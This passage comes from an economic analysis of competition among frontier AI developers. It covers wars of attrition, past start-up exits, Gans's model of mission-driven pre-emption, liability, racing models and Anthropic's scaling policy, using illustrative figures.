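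There are also more than two frontier developers. Bulow and Klemperer (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, found that when a market has several more companies than it can support, the ones with the least to gain drop out at once until only one too many is left. If six developers were competing for three places, two would leave immediately and the other four would keep competing. Most exits could then happen quickly, and only the last few companies would go through an expensive fight.

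### What a mission changes

The companies in these models want only profit. A mission-driven developer, which maximises Π + λS, also counts the good that a generation of AI models does. If it values that good at $4 billion or more, it will want to continue through a shared generation even if it knows the commercial developer will never leave. But it can keep operating at a loss only while donors, investors or its own revenue pay for it.

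The commercial developer should therefore ask how many more shared generations its rival can afford. For the example, the table shows the cost of outlasting the rival and the value of then having the market to itself, in today's money.

| Shared generations until the rival's money runs out | Cost of outlasting it | Value of the market afterwards | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0bn | $9.5bn | +$5.5bn |
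| 2 | $7.3bn | $7.9bn | +$0.6bn |
| 3 | $10.0bn | $6.5bn | −$3.5bn |

Outlasting a rival is profitable if the rival can afford two more generations of models, but not if it can afford three. Funding three generations would take about $16 billion in hand: $8 billion for the first model, and $4 billion for each of the next two in addition to what the previous model brought in. If a mission-driven developer could prove that it had this money and was bound to spend it on staying in the market, the commercial developer would have a reason to leave immediately, and the mission-driven developer might never have to spend most of the money.

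In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, companies give up sooner when their rival is more likely to be one that never leaves, even if they aren't certain that it is. In an experiment by Oprea and colleagues, contests also ended sooner when players were more likely to draw costs low enough to stay for ever.

Myatt (2005) argues in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* that if everyone expects one side to be weaker, that side almost always leaves at the start, even when it is the stronger one. A developer therefore gains from convincing others that it is devoted and well funded, whether or not it is. An assessor should give more weight to money already in the bank than to a chief executive's promise never to quit.

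Myatt's result depends on a clear difference in expectations. When the two sides look alike beforehand, they fight. The chance that a player is bound to fight for ever must also be tiny. If it is larger, the weaker side leaves quickly but not instantly. In *The War of Attrition under Uncertainty*, Décamps, Gensbittel and Mariotti (2023) construct an equilibrium in which two companies fight on at a loss although one would recover more than the other by closing down. The companies' share prices move in opposite directions during the fight in this equilibrium, because bad news for one is good news for the other. Investors could look for this pattern if OpenAI joins Anthropic on the stock market.

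A mission can also make a developer leave sooner. If it wants somebody to build safe and widely available AI, and its rival would do that well, it has little reason to spend $4 billion doing the same. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is ahead of it follows this logic. A developer might also stop because it fears a catastrophe, even if it could afford to continue.

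### Who can afford to stay

The table compares the funding of five developers, using the figures given earlier for their finances.

| Developer | What would pay for a loss | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $146.6bn in cash, short-term investments and credit, plus $79bn from its share sale | $70.7bn of infrastructure bills due within a year |
| OpenAI | Revenue and new investment | A projected cash outflow of $278bn from 2026 to 2030 |
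| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's other businesses | Alphabet's willingness to pay |
| DeepSeek | Its founder's hedge fund | Not public |
| Allen Institute for AI | $152m promised in 2025, as well as other donations | The promise covers less than 2% of an $8bn model |

Reserves are the most dependable source of money for covering losses, because the developer already has them and no funder has to agree again. Committed funding is less dependable because the funder can withhold it if its conditions aren't met. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists mainly of OpenAI shares, so it would shrink just when OpenAI needed rescuing. A donor whose money came from somewhere else would be much more useful during a long period of losses.

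A laboratory with a rich parent company can survive losses the longest. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising, and could easily cover a $4 billion loss every two years. It is less clear whether Alphabet would want to, because it also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing. If Anthropic left the market, Alphabet would lose a customer and probably much of its investment, so it has less to gain from outlasting Anthropic than a rival with no such ties.

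Contracts with suppliers can also keep a developer in the market. Suppose the commercial developer in the example owes half of its $8 billion whether or not it trains the next model, and can't sublet what it has reserved. By stopping, it would save only $4 billion and give up a model worth $4 billion. It would have no reason to leave, even if its rival were certain to stay. Anthropic's fixed computing contracts have this effect, though they also make the company more likely to run out of cash.

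A good offer from a buyer, by contrast, gives a developer more reason to leave. Suppose a larger company offers $2 billion for the developer's team and technology, and the offer lapses if the developer stays in the market. Sharing the market with its rival for another generation then costs the developer $6 billion in all, including the lost offer, and staying is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a 63% chance of quitting. In 2024, three well-known start-ups cut back or gave up their work on large models after such deals.

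### Inflection, Adept and Character.AI

A lack of capital best explains Adept's exit. Adept was building AI agents to carry out tasks on a computer, and it trained its own models to run them. According to AWSInsider's *Amazon Snags Adept Execs* (2024), it raised $350 million in 2023 at a valuation above $1 billion, and later approached Meta and Microsoft as possible partners. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's co-founders. Reuters' *Amazon lures cofounders from startup Adept to bolster AI efforts* (2024) reports that Adept stayed independent and that Amazon agreed to pay for a licence to some of Adept's technology.

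Adept said its original plan would have meant "spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", and that it would now concentrate on agents. Maginative's *Amazon Hires Adept AI Founders, Licenses Their Tech* mentions fierce competition from large technology companies and rising training costs. Rivals may have made investors more reluctant, but nothing suggests that a mission-driven rival in particular did so. If one model cost $8 billion, as in the example, Adept's $350 million would have paid for about 4% of it.

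Inflection had more money but too few users. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in 2022, and it raised $1.3 billion in 2023. Its free chatbot, Pi, was designed to be sympathetic. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and nearly all of the team, and Inflection turned to business customers. *Why Microsoft's surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection...* (Robison, 2024) quotes Hoffman's assurance that all of Inflection's investors would have a "good outcome".

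The UK's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the deal as a merger in *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). It found that Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy. But Pi ranked tenth of 14 chatbots by UK web visits in February 2024, with a share below 5%, compared with 60% to 70% for ChatGPT. Visits to many of Pi's competitors were also growing much faster. Microsoft argued that Pi had so few users that subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development.

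Microsoft had an interest in describing Inflection as weak, since regulators worry less when a weak competitor disappears. But the CMA found that rival developers didn't regard Pi as much of a threat either, and it concluded that Inflection would have faced significant challenges in winning customers from its competitors.

OpenAI, which a nonprofit controlled at the time, was therefore the largest obstacle to Pi's growth. But this isn't evidence that OpenAI's mission drove Inflection out, because Google also offered a free chatbot, which had 10% to 20% of UK visits, and a commercial company in OpenAI's position would have had good reason to do the same. Inflection stopped competing even though it was itself a public benefit corporation.

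The effect of other developers' models is clearest at Character.AI, whose chatbots imitate historical and fictional characters. It received 5% to 10% of the UK visits that the CMA counted in February 2024, more than Anthropic's Claude. In August 2024 its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology. Huang and Martineau's *Before Google's $2.7 Billion Deal With AI Startup, a Stark Warning* puts the deal at $2.7 billion. VentureBeat's *Google strikes licensing deal with Character AI and poaches top executives* reports that most employees stayed.

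Character.AI said it would make greater use of other companies' models alongside its own because "many more pre-trained models are now available" (quoted in Willison, 2024). If it could get a good enough model elsewhere, training its own added little profit, even though its product still had millions of users.

This may not be the whole explanation. Huang reports in *Character, a Chatbot Pioneer, Mulls Deals With Rivals Google and Meta* that larger rivals had begun to move into Character.AI's market before the deal. Its user growth had slowed sharply by late summer, and the founders had a very good offer. Character.AI also didn't need a mission-driven developer to supply the models it could switch to, since Meta, a commercial company, was the best-known supplier of open weights at the time.

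In all three cases, the start-ups were much weaker than their competitors and left within about three years of starting. This fits Bulow and Klemperer's prediction better than a long war of attrition, in which two equally matched developers lose money for years until one gives up.

### Exits since 2024

01.AI, a Chinese start-up founded by the investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee, had stopped training very large models by early 2025. Some of the staff who had worked on them moved to Alibaba, and 01.AI began selling business services built on DeepSeek's open models. Lee said that only large companies could still afford to train the biggest models, which suggests that 01.AI stopped for lack of capital. But DeepSeek's free weights also gave 01.AI a cheap alternative to training its own models, as other companies' models had for Character.AI. Since DeepSeek's λ is unknown, we can't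 tell from this case whether a mission determined which company stopped.

The largest developers have not left, and Anthropic and OpenAI are still rapidly increasing their spending on computing. xAI has agreed to supply Anthropic with computing. It can't train its own models on chips that it rents to a competitor, and it would lose the rent if it took them back. This makes competing at the frontier more expensive for xAI, but the rent could also help to pay for its next model. Anthropic can cancel most of the contract at short notice, so xAI can't count on the income.

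### Celera and the Human Genome Project

The clearest case of a company facing a rival that would not leave comes from biology. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a public effort to read all of human DNA, funded mainly by the US government and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do the job in three years for about $300 million and sell subscriptions to its database.

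Venter suggested that the public scientists could sequence the mouse instead. In the model's terms, he was inviting his rival to quit. Within days, the Wellcome Trust announced it would double its funding for the British part of the work. The public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 and decided to produce a rough draft first. By the spring of 1999, it aimed to finish the draft within about a year.

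The public scientists also put new sequence data online within 24 hours. This reduced Celera's K, because the company could combine the public data with its own and do roughly half of the sequencing it had planned. But it also reduced π, because customers could download much of the same information for free. Celera could still charge for its software, analysis and own data, though researchers needed these less as the public version improved.

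The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000. Venter left in January 2002 as Celera turned to developing drugs. In 2005, Celera ended the subscriptions and released its human sequence data to the public.

Lack of capital can't explain this, since Celera had raised more than $900 million from shareholders in early 2000. It also had distribution, having signed up large drug companies and universities as subscribers, and its parent was the leading maker of sequencing machines. The parent even gained from the race by selling machines to both sides. The fall in biotechnology shares after March 2000 made drug development look more attractive than selling data, but it would have mattered less if Celera's main product hadn't had a free substitute. The rival therefore had a much stronger effect here than in any of the AI cases.

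Under the 42% rule, Celera should not have stayed for another round, because p was close to zero. However, the human genome had to be sequenced only once. The public funders knew roughly what finishing would cost, about $3 billion for the whole project, and their product didn't become obsolete a year later. A funder hoping to outlast a commercial AI developer would have to pay for one generation after another. In the example, covering a $4 billion loss every two years for as long as the commercial developer stayed could take an endowment of up to $23 billion, and considerably more if K kept rising.

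## Whether a mission-driven developer can keep riskier products off the market

Celera stopped selling its data after a public rival gave away a substitute. Some people who fund or join mission-driven AI developers hope that a safe product will similarly keep a dangerous one off the market, by arriving first or by winning over its customers. The economist Joshua Gans examined this strategy in the weeks after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. He concluded that it would not work even if OpenAI's founders were right in their assumptions about the world.

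### Gans's model

Gans made the argument in a 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, and explained it for general readers in an essay, *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* The journal version, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?* (Gans, 2025), reaches the same conclusion but words one of its two main results differently.

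The model concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the reasoning would apply to any AI product with a safer and a riskier version. Gans gives the mission-driven side favourable conditions by assuming that the dangers are real, that a safe version is possible and cheap to make, and that some funders will give up profit to have it built.

Gans's *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* describes two developers. The mission-driven one sells only safe AGI. It wants as little use of unrestricted AGI as possible, but its sales have to cover its development costs. In the earlier notation, it puts a very high λ on reducing unrestricted use, as long as Π does not fall below zero. The for-profit developer can also build AGI, at considerable cost, and may sell a safe version, an unrestricted one or both. Some users will pay extra for the unrestricted version, while others don't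 care which they get.

The two developers race to build AGI. Whichever finishes first sells alone until the other decides that entering the market is worth the cost, and then they compete. It is easiest to work backwards from the competition, because how hard each developer races depends on what it expects to earn there.

### When both products are on sale

Suppose 40 million people might use AGI and serving each one costs $50 a year. Each would pay up to $150 a year for the safe version. For the unrestricted version, each would pay up to an additional $0 to $200 a year, with people spread evenly across that range. These figures are illustrative and do not come from Gans.

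If the for-profit developer has the market to itself, it does best by selling both versions, the safe one at $150 and the unrestricted one at $250. Half the users choose each, and its profit is $6 billion a year, the same as in the base example. If it sold only the unrestricted version, it would charge $200, reach 30 million users and earn $4.5 billion. Gans points out that even a developer with no concern for safety therefore has a reason to sell a safe version, because it can then charge more to the people who want the unrestricted one.

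Now suppose the mission-driven developer enters with an equally good safe version. If the for-profit developer kept selling its safe version, the two developers would undercut each other until the price of the safe version reached $50. That would lower the price of the unrestricted version too, leaving the for-profit developer with $2 billion a year. It would earn at least as much by dropping its safe version and selling only the unrestricted one.

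| Mission-driven developer's price | Price of unrestricted version | Users of unrestricted version | For-profit developer's yearly profit | Mission-driven developer's yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not on sale | $250 | 20.0m | $6.0bn | none |
| $117 | $183 | 26.7m | $3.6bn | $0.9bn |
| $70 | $160 | 22.0m | $2.4bn | $0.4bn |
| $50 (serving cost) | $150 | 20.0m | $2.0bn | $0 |
| Free | $125 | 15.0m | $1.1bn | −$1.25bn |

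If the mission-driven developer charges $150 or more, the for-profit developer can carry on as before. If it charges anything between $50 and $150, it makes matters worse by its own standard, because the for-profit developer cuts the price of the unrestricted version to keep its customers and no longer steers any of them towards a safe version.

The share of users who choose the unrestricted version is

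½ + m/(2G)

where m is the mission-driven developer's price minus its serving cost, and G is the most that anyone would pay extra for the unrestricted version. The share is one half when the for-profit developer is alone. Competition therefore reduces unrestricted use only if m is negative, which means selling at a loss.

Gans's first negative result, in the 2023 paper, is that the mission-driven developer has "neither the incentive nor ability" to minimise unrestricted use once both products exist. It has no incentive to compete at a price that earns money, because doing so would increase unrestricted use, and it can't afford a price that would reduce that use. In the 2025 version, Gans instead writes that the developer could minimise unrestricted use, but only "at a prohibitive financial cost". In the example, removing the unrestricted version would mean paying every user $150 a year to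 take the safe one, at a loss of $8 billion a year.

Whether the cost is prohibitive depends on the funder. Giving the safe version away costs $1.25 billion in the first year and about $2 billion over the model's life, on top of the $8 billion to build it. A few rich donors could pay that for one generation. The for-profit developer's model would then be worth only $1.9 billion, so the developer would have no reason to pay $8 billion for the next one. Much of the first result therefore depends on the break-even constraint, which doesn't apply to a funder willing to lose money generation after generation.

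The result also depends on the for-profit developer having a safe version of its own. Without one, 30 million people would be using the unrestricted version before the mission-driven developer entered, and its entry would cut that number to 26.7 million at a price of $117, or to 22 million at $70. The assumption that safety is cheap therefore rules out the situation in which the mission-driven developer is most useful, even though it looks favorable to that developer. An assessor should ask whether commercial rivals already sell, or could easily make, something about as safe.

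The number of users is a good measure of risk for harms such as fraud or bad advice, which grow with use. It is a worse measure of catastrophic risk, because a single user, theft or training accident might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cutting the number of users from 20 million to 15 million would then help only a little. To prevent a catastrophe, the mission-driven developer would need to stop anyone from building the unrestricted version.

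### Getting there first

Pre-emption can work in Gans's model. If the mission-driven developer is already selling safe AGI, the for-profit one expects lower profits and may decide not to enter. For this to last without donations, the development cost K has to satisfy

π_shared/(r + δ) < K ≤ π_safe/(r + δ)

Here π_shared is the for-profit developer's profit flow once it competes with the established rival, and π_safe is what the mission-driven developer earns by selling the safe version alone. The left side is the condition for keeping the for-profit developer out, and the right side is the condition for the mission-driven developer to break even.

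If the mission-driven developer charges $70 once it has competition, π_shared is $2.4 billion and the for-profit developer's model is worth $4 billion. Without competition, the mission-driven developer could sell the safe version to all 40 million people at $150 and earn $4 billion a year, so its model would be worth $6.7 billion. Pre-emption is therefore possible if K is between $4 billion and $6.7 billion.

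The mission-driven developer would have difficulty finishing first. A for-profit developer that finished first would sell both the safe and the riskier version, and its model would be worth $10 billion. It can afford to build as soon as K falls to $10 billion, while the mission-driven developer has to wait until K falls to $6.7 billion. If costs halve every year, the mission-driven developer has to wait seven months longer. According to Gans, a monopolist selling only the safe product earns less than one selling both, so the for-profit developer has a stronger incentive to finish first and more money to spend on doing so.

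Gans accepts that the mission-driven developer might win the race by luck and, if K is in the right range, keep the unrestricted version off the market. But he thinks it more likely that the for-profit developer would find entry worthwhile anyway. By the first result, the mission-driven developer would then have helped bring about the kind of competition that spreads the unrestricted version, so it would have done better not to push hard to win. Gans concludes that its existence makes no difference to which products people end up with.

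Like the first result, the second depends on the break-even constraint. It also assumes that the unrestricted version brings in extra money and that K falls. If K stayed at $5 billion, a mission-driven developer that entered the market first could hold it indefinitely.

### A worked example of pre-emption

Gans concedes only that a mission-driven developer might "delay things". Suppose a new capability costs $20 billion to develop today and the cost halves every year. A model with this capability is worth $10 billion to a commercial developer with no rival and $4 billion to one that faces an established rival. A mission-driven developer willing to pay $20 billion enters immediately.

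| Time from now | Cost of the capability | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $20bn | The mission-driven developer enters |
| 1 year | $10bn | A commercial developer would break even if it were alone |
| 2.3 years | $4bn | A commercial developer breaks even against the established rival |

Early entry delays the commercial developer by about 1.3 years and does not stop it. If the cost halves every h years, the delay is

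h · log₂(V_alone/V_shared)

where V_alone and V_shared are the two values of the commercial developer's model. The starting cost doesn't appear in the formula. A cost that halved every six months would reduce the delay to eight months, and so would a market that doubled in value every year while the cost kept halving yearly.

The mission-driven developer in this example pays far more than it needs to by entering today. No commercial developer could have broken even in the first year, so entering just before that year ends, when the cost is about $10 billion, would produce just as much delay. After counting what it earns from the safe version, the developer loses about $15 billion by entering today and $6 billion by waiting. Entering later costs about $4.6 billion for each year of delay.

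Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the safe model is still a strong competitor when the commercial developer decides whether to enter. A model that loses half its earning power in 17 months won't be, unless its developer keeps paying to update it.

A delay can be worthwhile because researchers may use the time to learn how to make the riskier product safer, and governments may use it to pass a law or prepare for misuse. If neither happens, the same product arrives 1.3 years later and does the same harm. Before paying for a delay, a funder should therefore ask who would use the time and for what.

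### Why the dates might be different

One year and 2.3 years are break-even dates, not optimal waiting dates. A developer that enters on its break-even date makes no profit, and by waiting it could build the same model for less. The best moment to enter, for a developer with no rival to fear, is when the cost has fallen to

K = rV/(r + g)

where V is the value of the model and g is the rate at which the cost falls, 0.69 for a cost that halves yearly. At a 10% discount rate, the commercial developer would wait until the cost was about $1.3 billion, four years from now. Against an established rival, it would wait 5.3 years. The delay is again 1.3 years.

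However, a developer that might be beaten to the market can't wait for the best moment. Entering second after 5.3 years is worth about $2.1 billion today, and from about 1.4 years onwards entering first is worth more than that. If the commercial developer expects the mission-driven one to enter at any time after 1.4 years, it will try to enter just before it.

A mission-driven developer that has to break even can't enter until the capability costs $6.7 billion or less, which takes at least 1.6 years. The commercial developer would anticipate this and enter first. The unrestricted product would then reach the market more than two years earlier than if the mission-driven developer had credibly committed to staying out. To prevent this, the mission-driven developer would have to enter before 1.4 years have passed, when the capability still costs more than $7.6 billion, and accept a loss.

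This acceleration is large because the example has only one commercial developer, which would otherwise have released its product later. If several commercial developers fear one another, they will have moved their release dates forward before a mission-driven one appears, so its arrival changes much less.

### If a safer product sells better

Gans assumes that nobody prefers the safe version at the same price, but some customers will pay extra for a reliable model. Felstead accepts that developers may have a profit motive to make AI safe if there is market demand for it or they fear regulation, but warns that fierce competition can distort this calculation.

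Suppose the most anyone would pay extra for the unrestricted version is $100 instead of $200. The commercial developer's model is then worth $8.3 billion without a rival and $2.4 billion against a rival that charges $70. Pre-emption delays it by 1.8 years instead of 1.3, and the mission-driven developer's handicap in the race shrinks from seven months to four.

If most customers want the safe version, however, a commercial developer will sell it too, so a good outcome is more likely and depends less on having a mission-driven developer. The mission-driven developer might still be useful by proving that the demand exists, or by working out how to satisfy it first.

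### Making the riskier product more expensive

In Gans's model, the mission-driven developer can influence its rival only through competition, whereas a law can also change the rival's costs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that companies consider the immediate benefits of deploying AI but leave the risk to society, unless liability or some other charge makes them pay for it.

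Suppose a liability law costs the for-profit developer an average of $100 a year for each user of the unrestricted version. With no mission-driven rival, the developer would raise its price from $250 to $300, and the number of users would fall from 20 million to 10 million. To achieve the same reduction through competition, a mission-driven developer would have to lose $3 billion a year.

Liability also makes pre-emption more effective. The for-profit developer's model would be worth $7.5 billion without a rival, but only $1.2 billion against one that charged $70. Early entry by the mission-driven developer would then delay the for-profit model by 2.6 years, twice as long as without liability.

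Liability may matter even more when a disaster would hurt everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two developers deciding when to race for AGI. According to the summary in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when each compares leading with following. Both may therefore race even when the expected value, after accounting for the risk, is negative. Tan calls the range of values in which this happens the "suicide region". Making each developer liable for its own system raises the value AGI must have for racing to be worthwhile.

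*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes stricter liability for the most dangerous systems and lighter oversight for less powerful or more specialised ones. The stricter liability would fall mainly on the unrestricted product in Gans's model. It would be less effective against the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns, so damage beyond that has little effect on its decisions. Compulsory insurance or approval before release would address this problem better than lawsuits afterwards.

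A mission-driven developer can support liability laws, and its support may carry weight because the laws would also apply to it. But researchers, insurers and campaigners can argue for these laws without building a frontier model, so the developer's contribution is what it adds to their efforts, such as evidence about dangerous capabilities that only someone with a frontier model can collect.

### Anthropic's case for building at the frontier

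Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet". In *Claude's Constitution*, the company's statement of how its models should behave, Askell and Carlsmith write that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. They add that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

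Gans also assumes that powerful AI is coming regardless, since a for-profit developer can always build it. He shows that, in this case, selling a safe product is not enough to keep the unrestricted one off the market. Anthropic's case must therefore rest on its rivals being unable or unwilling to make an equally safe product, or on influence outside the market.

The best evidence of such influence is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework introduced in September 2023. The policy committed the company to stricter safeguards whenever its models became dangerous in specified ways, such as by helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic hoped other developers would copy the policy, a process it calls a "race to the top".

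In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that some companies added bioweapons filters similar to Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic is judging its own success, however, and the British government also encouraged these policies by asking leading developers to publish theirs before its summit in November 2023. It would be fair to credit Anthropic with supplying a model that others could copy, though some would probably have written a policy anyway.

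The publication requirements also do little to keep products off the market. A developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk, but it can usually still sell the product.

Anthropic had expected that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it acknowledges that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials gave ambiguous results and took so long that more powerful models were available by the end. Meanwhile, governments became more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

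The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the old policy presented some of those recommendations as commitments Anthropic would keep on its own. Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever other developers do.

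Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason close to Gans's. If one developer paused while the others carried on, those with "the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It has also promised to follow the industry-wide recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too.

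A promise of this kind could succeed where acting alone fails, because the developer that keeps it does not fall behind. But nobody can rely on it without a way to check what the other developers are doing. Anthropic thinks the best solution is probably for outside bodies to oversee all frontier developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough. Gans goes further and concludes that lasting safety points to a global development effort run by governments. Both accept that one careful company can't control the total risk.

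Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a small real-life example of the same problem. By refusing, Anthropic kept Claude out of some military uses, but it could not stop the Pentagon from asking another developer.

The case for entry also assumes that the developer's aims will last. Gans treats the social aim as fixed, which favours the mission-driven side. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, from the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit, because their structures restrain shareholders but not other powerful groups with a stake in the company. If a mission-driven developer later started selling unrestricted products, its entry would have added a competitor of the kind it meant to keep out.

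### The critics' case against entry

Critics reply that a developer that enters the race to make it safer also speeds it up. Tan calls the reasoning for entering "benevolent preemption" and cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei as an example. The developer believes that its rivals are less careful, so it concludes that the danger is greater if one of them wins the race. Tan connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues. When several developers each believe that only they can be trusted, they all hurry, and the total risk can rise even if all of them are sincere.

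*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some support for this. Participants became more likely to choose unsafe development once a competitor had done so, and their attitude to risk did not significantly predict those choices after accounting for the history of the race and their position in it. If people who dislike risk behave like this under pressure, careful founders might too. Mission-driven founders may hold out for longer than volunteers in a game, but they also have much more at stake.

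A mission-driven developer can also speed up its rivals if they learn from its work. In the pre-emption example, early entry delays the commercial developer from year 1 to year 2.3. But if others learn from the new model how to build the same capability for half the cost, the delay shrinks to about four months. At 40% of the cost there is no delay, and below that the riskier product arrives earlier than it would have without the mission-driven developer. Publishing methods, releasing weights and losing staff to competitors all tend to speed up rivals, and so does showing investors that a product can make money.

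OpenAI's history fits the critics' account fairly well. OpenAI began as a mission-driven developer and is now largely commercial, and its former staff founded Anthropic, so one mission-driven entry led to two of the strongest competitors in today's market. But Google already owned DeepMind when OpenAI began, and Google developed the transformer, so frontier AI would have arrived without OpenAI, though perhaps more slowly.

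Whether a mission-driven challenger delays a riskier product or speeds it up depends mostly on what commercial developers would have done otherwise. The challenger brings the product forward by years only if they would have waited. If several were already racing to release it, the challenger can't delay it by much either. Anthropic's entry in 2021 was somewhere between these cases, and its effect on the pace of development remains uncertain.

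A new mission-driven developer that entered in late 2026 would join a market where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and several Chinese companies already competed. It would be unlikely to speed them up much, and it would be too late to pre-empt the kinds of product they already sell. Its funders would need to point to a safe product that those companies can't or won't make, a standard that they would copy, or a future capability that it could reach first. A public developer might do more. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that cautious public entry into the race can improve welfare in some environments, as can consolidation and mechanisms that commit developers to caution.

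## How the competition affects speed and spending on safety

A mission-driven developer that can't keep a riskier product off the market may still change how fast its rivals work and how much they spend on safety. Economists have built several models of this, most in 2026. In nearly all of them, a developer keeps the gains from its own speed but shares the added danger with everyone else. The models differ in how rivals respond when one developer slows down.

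*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team with a large lead can be careful and still win, while evenly matched teams give up safety to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found that extra teams, more hostility between them, and better information about rivals' capabilities can each increase the danger. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, point out that this race is static, so no team can watch another slow down and respond.

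### One more developer

In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each developer divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves its chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. If more developers share the same total money and talent, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

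A new developer usually also brings new money. In the model, more money per developer always speeds up AGI, but it can make AGI safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of competitors. According to the Harris School of Public Policy's account of the work (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few developers, because each can then afford to spend more on both speed and safety.

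Beyond a critical number of developers, the effect reverses, and developers race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. As an illustration, suppose that winning safely is worth $100 billion to a developer, that a catastrophe costs every developer $150 billion, whoever causes it, and that the chance of a catastrophe is 20% with two developers, 40% with four and 45% with five. The expected value of AGI to the winner is then $50 billion with two developers, zero with four and −$12.5 billion with five.

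The fifth developer races anyway "because other firms are racing", as Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists, put it. If it stays out, it still has a 40% chance of suffering the catastrophe and loses $60 billion on average. If it joins, it has a one-in-five chance of winning, and its average loss is $56.5 billion. It gains from joining as long as it adds less than

p(1 − d)W/X

to the probability of a catastrophe. Here p is its chance of winning, d is the probability of a catastrophe if it joins, W is the prize and X is its loss from a catastrophe. In the example the limit is 7.3 percentage points, and the fifth developer adds only five. All five would be better off if nobody built AGI.

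A mission-driven developer that also counted the harm to the public would have a much larger X. If X were ten times as large, the limit would fall to 0.7 points, and the developer would stay out of the race unless it expected to make it safer. The "suicide region" in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* follows similar logic, but its racers are states that expect to lose their sovereignty if they come second, which is a greater loss than companies face.

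Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a developer can sometimes improve matters by committing to go slower. If its rivals believe the commitment, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. A public project that puts safety first could have the same effect. But it would also add a competitor, so it helps only if its caution influences the others enough to offset the added competition. Rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a public project if the next government might redirect it towards speed.

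### When two developers would stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh use a model of two developers to work out why.

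Each developer's profits rise as its own technology advances and fall as its rival's does. Further development risks a disaster that permanently ends both developers' profits. The rate at which disaster arrives (the hazard) depends only on the more advanced developer and drops to zero once both have stopped. A developer that stops can't restart, but it keeps earning from what it has already built.

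Let a be the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit while its rival stands still, and let h be the hazard. A developer whose rival has stopped should stop as well once

a ≤ h

because the danger of going further then outweighs the extra profit. If the two can see each other's decisions immediately, neither goes beyond the point where this condition holds for equally advanced developers. Each knows that if it stops there, the other will notice and stop too.

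Suppose each developer's own progress raises its profit by 30% a year (a = 30%), the other's progress lowers that profit by 20% a year, and the risk of disaster starts at 5% a year and doubles annually. Both developers stop after 2.6 years, by which time there has been a 30% chance of disaster. If they could commit to a common stopping date, they would stop after one year, with a 7% chance of disaster, because progress by both raises each one's profit by only 10% a year.

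Although both developers in the model care only about profit, we can infer that a mission-driven developer would want to stop sooner than its rival. If it gave the harm to others the same weight as its own lost profits, it would count the initial 5% hazard as 10%. That is enough to cancel the gain from joint progress, so it would want both developers to stop immediately. But stopping alone would achieve nothing in this example, because the commercial developer would still continue to 2.6 years. In other versions of the model, a developer gains less from progress when its rival is further behind, so an early stop does lead the rival to stop somewhat sooner.

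### Transparency and trust

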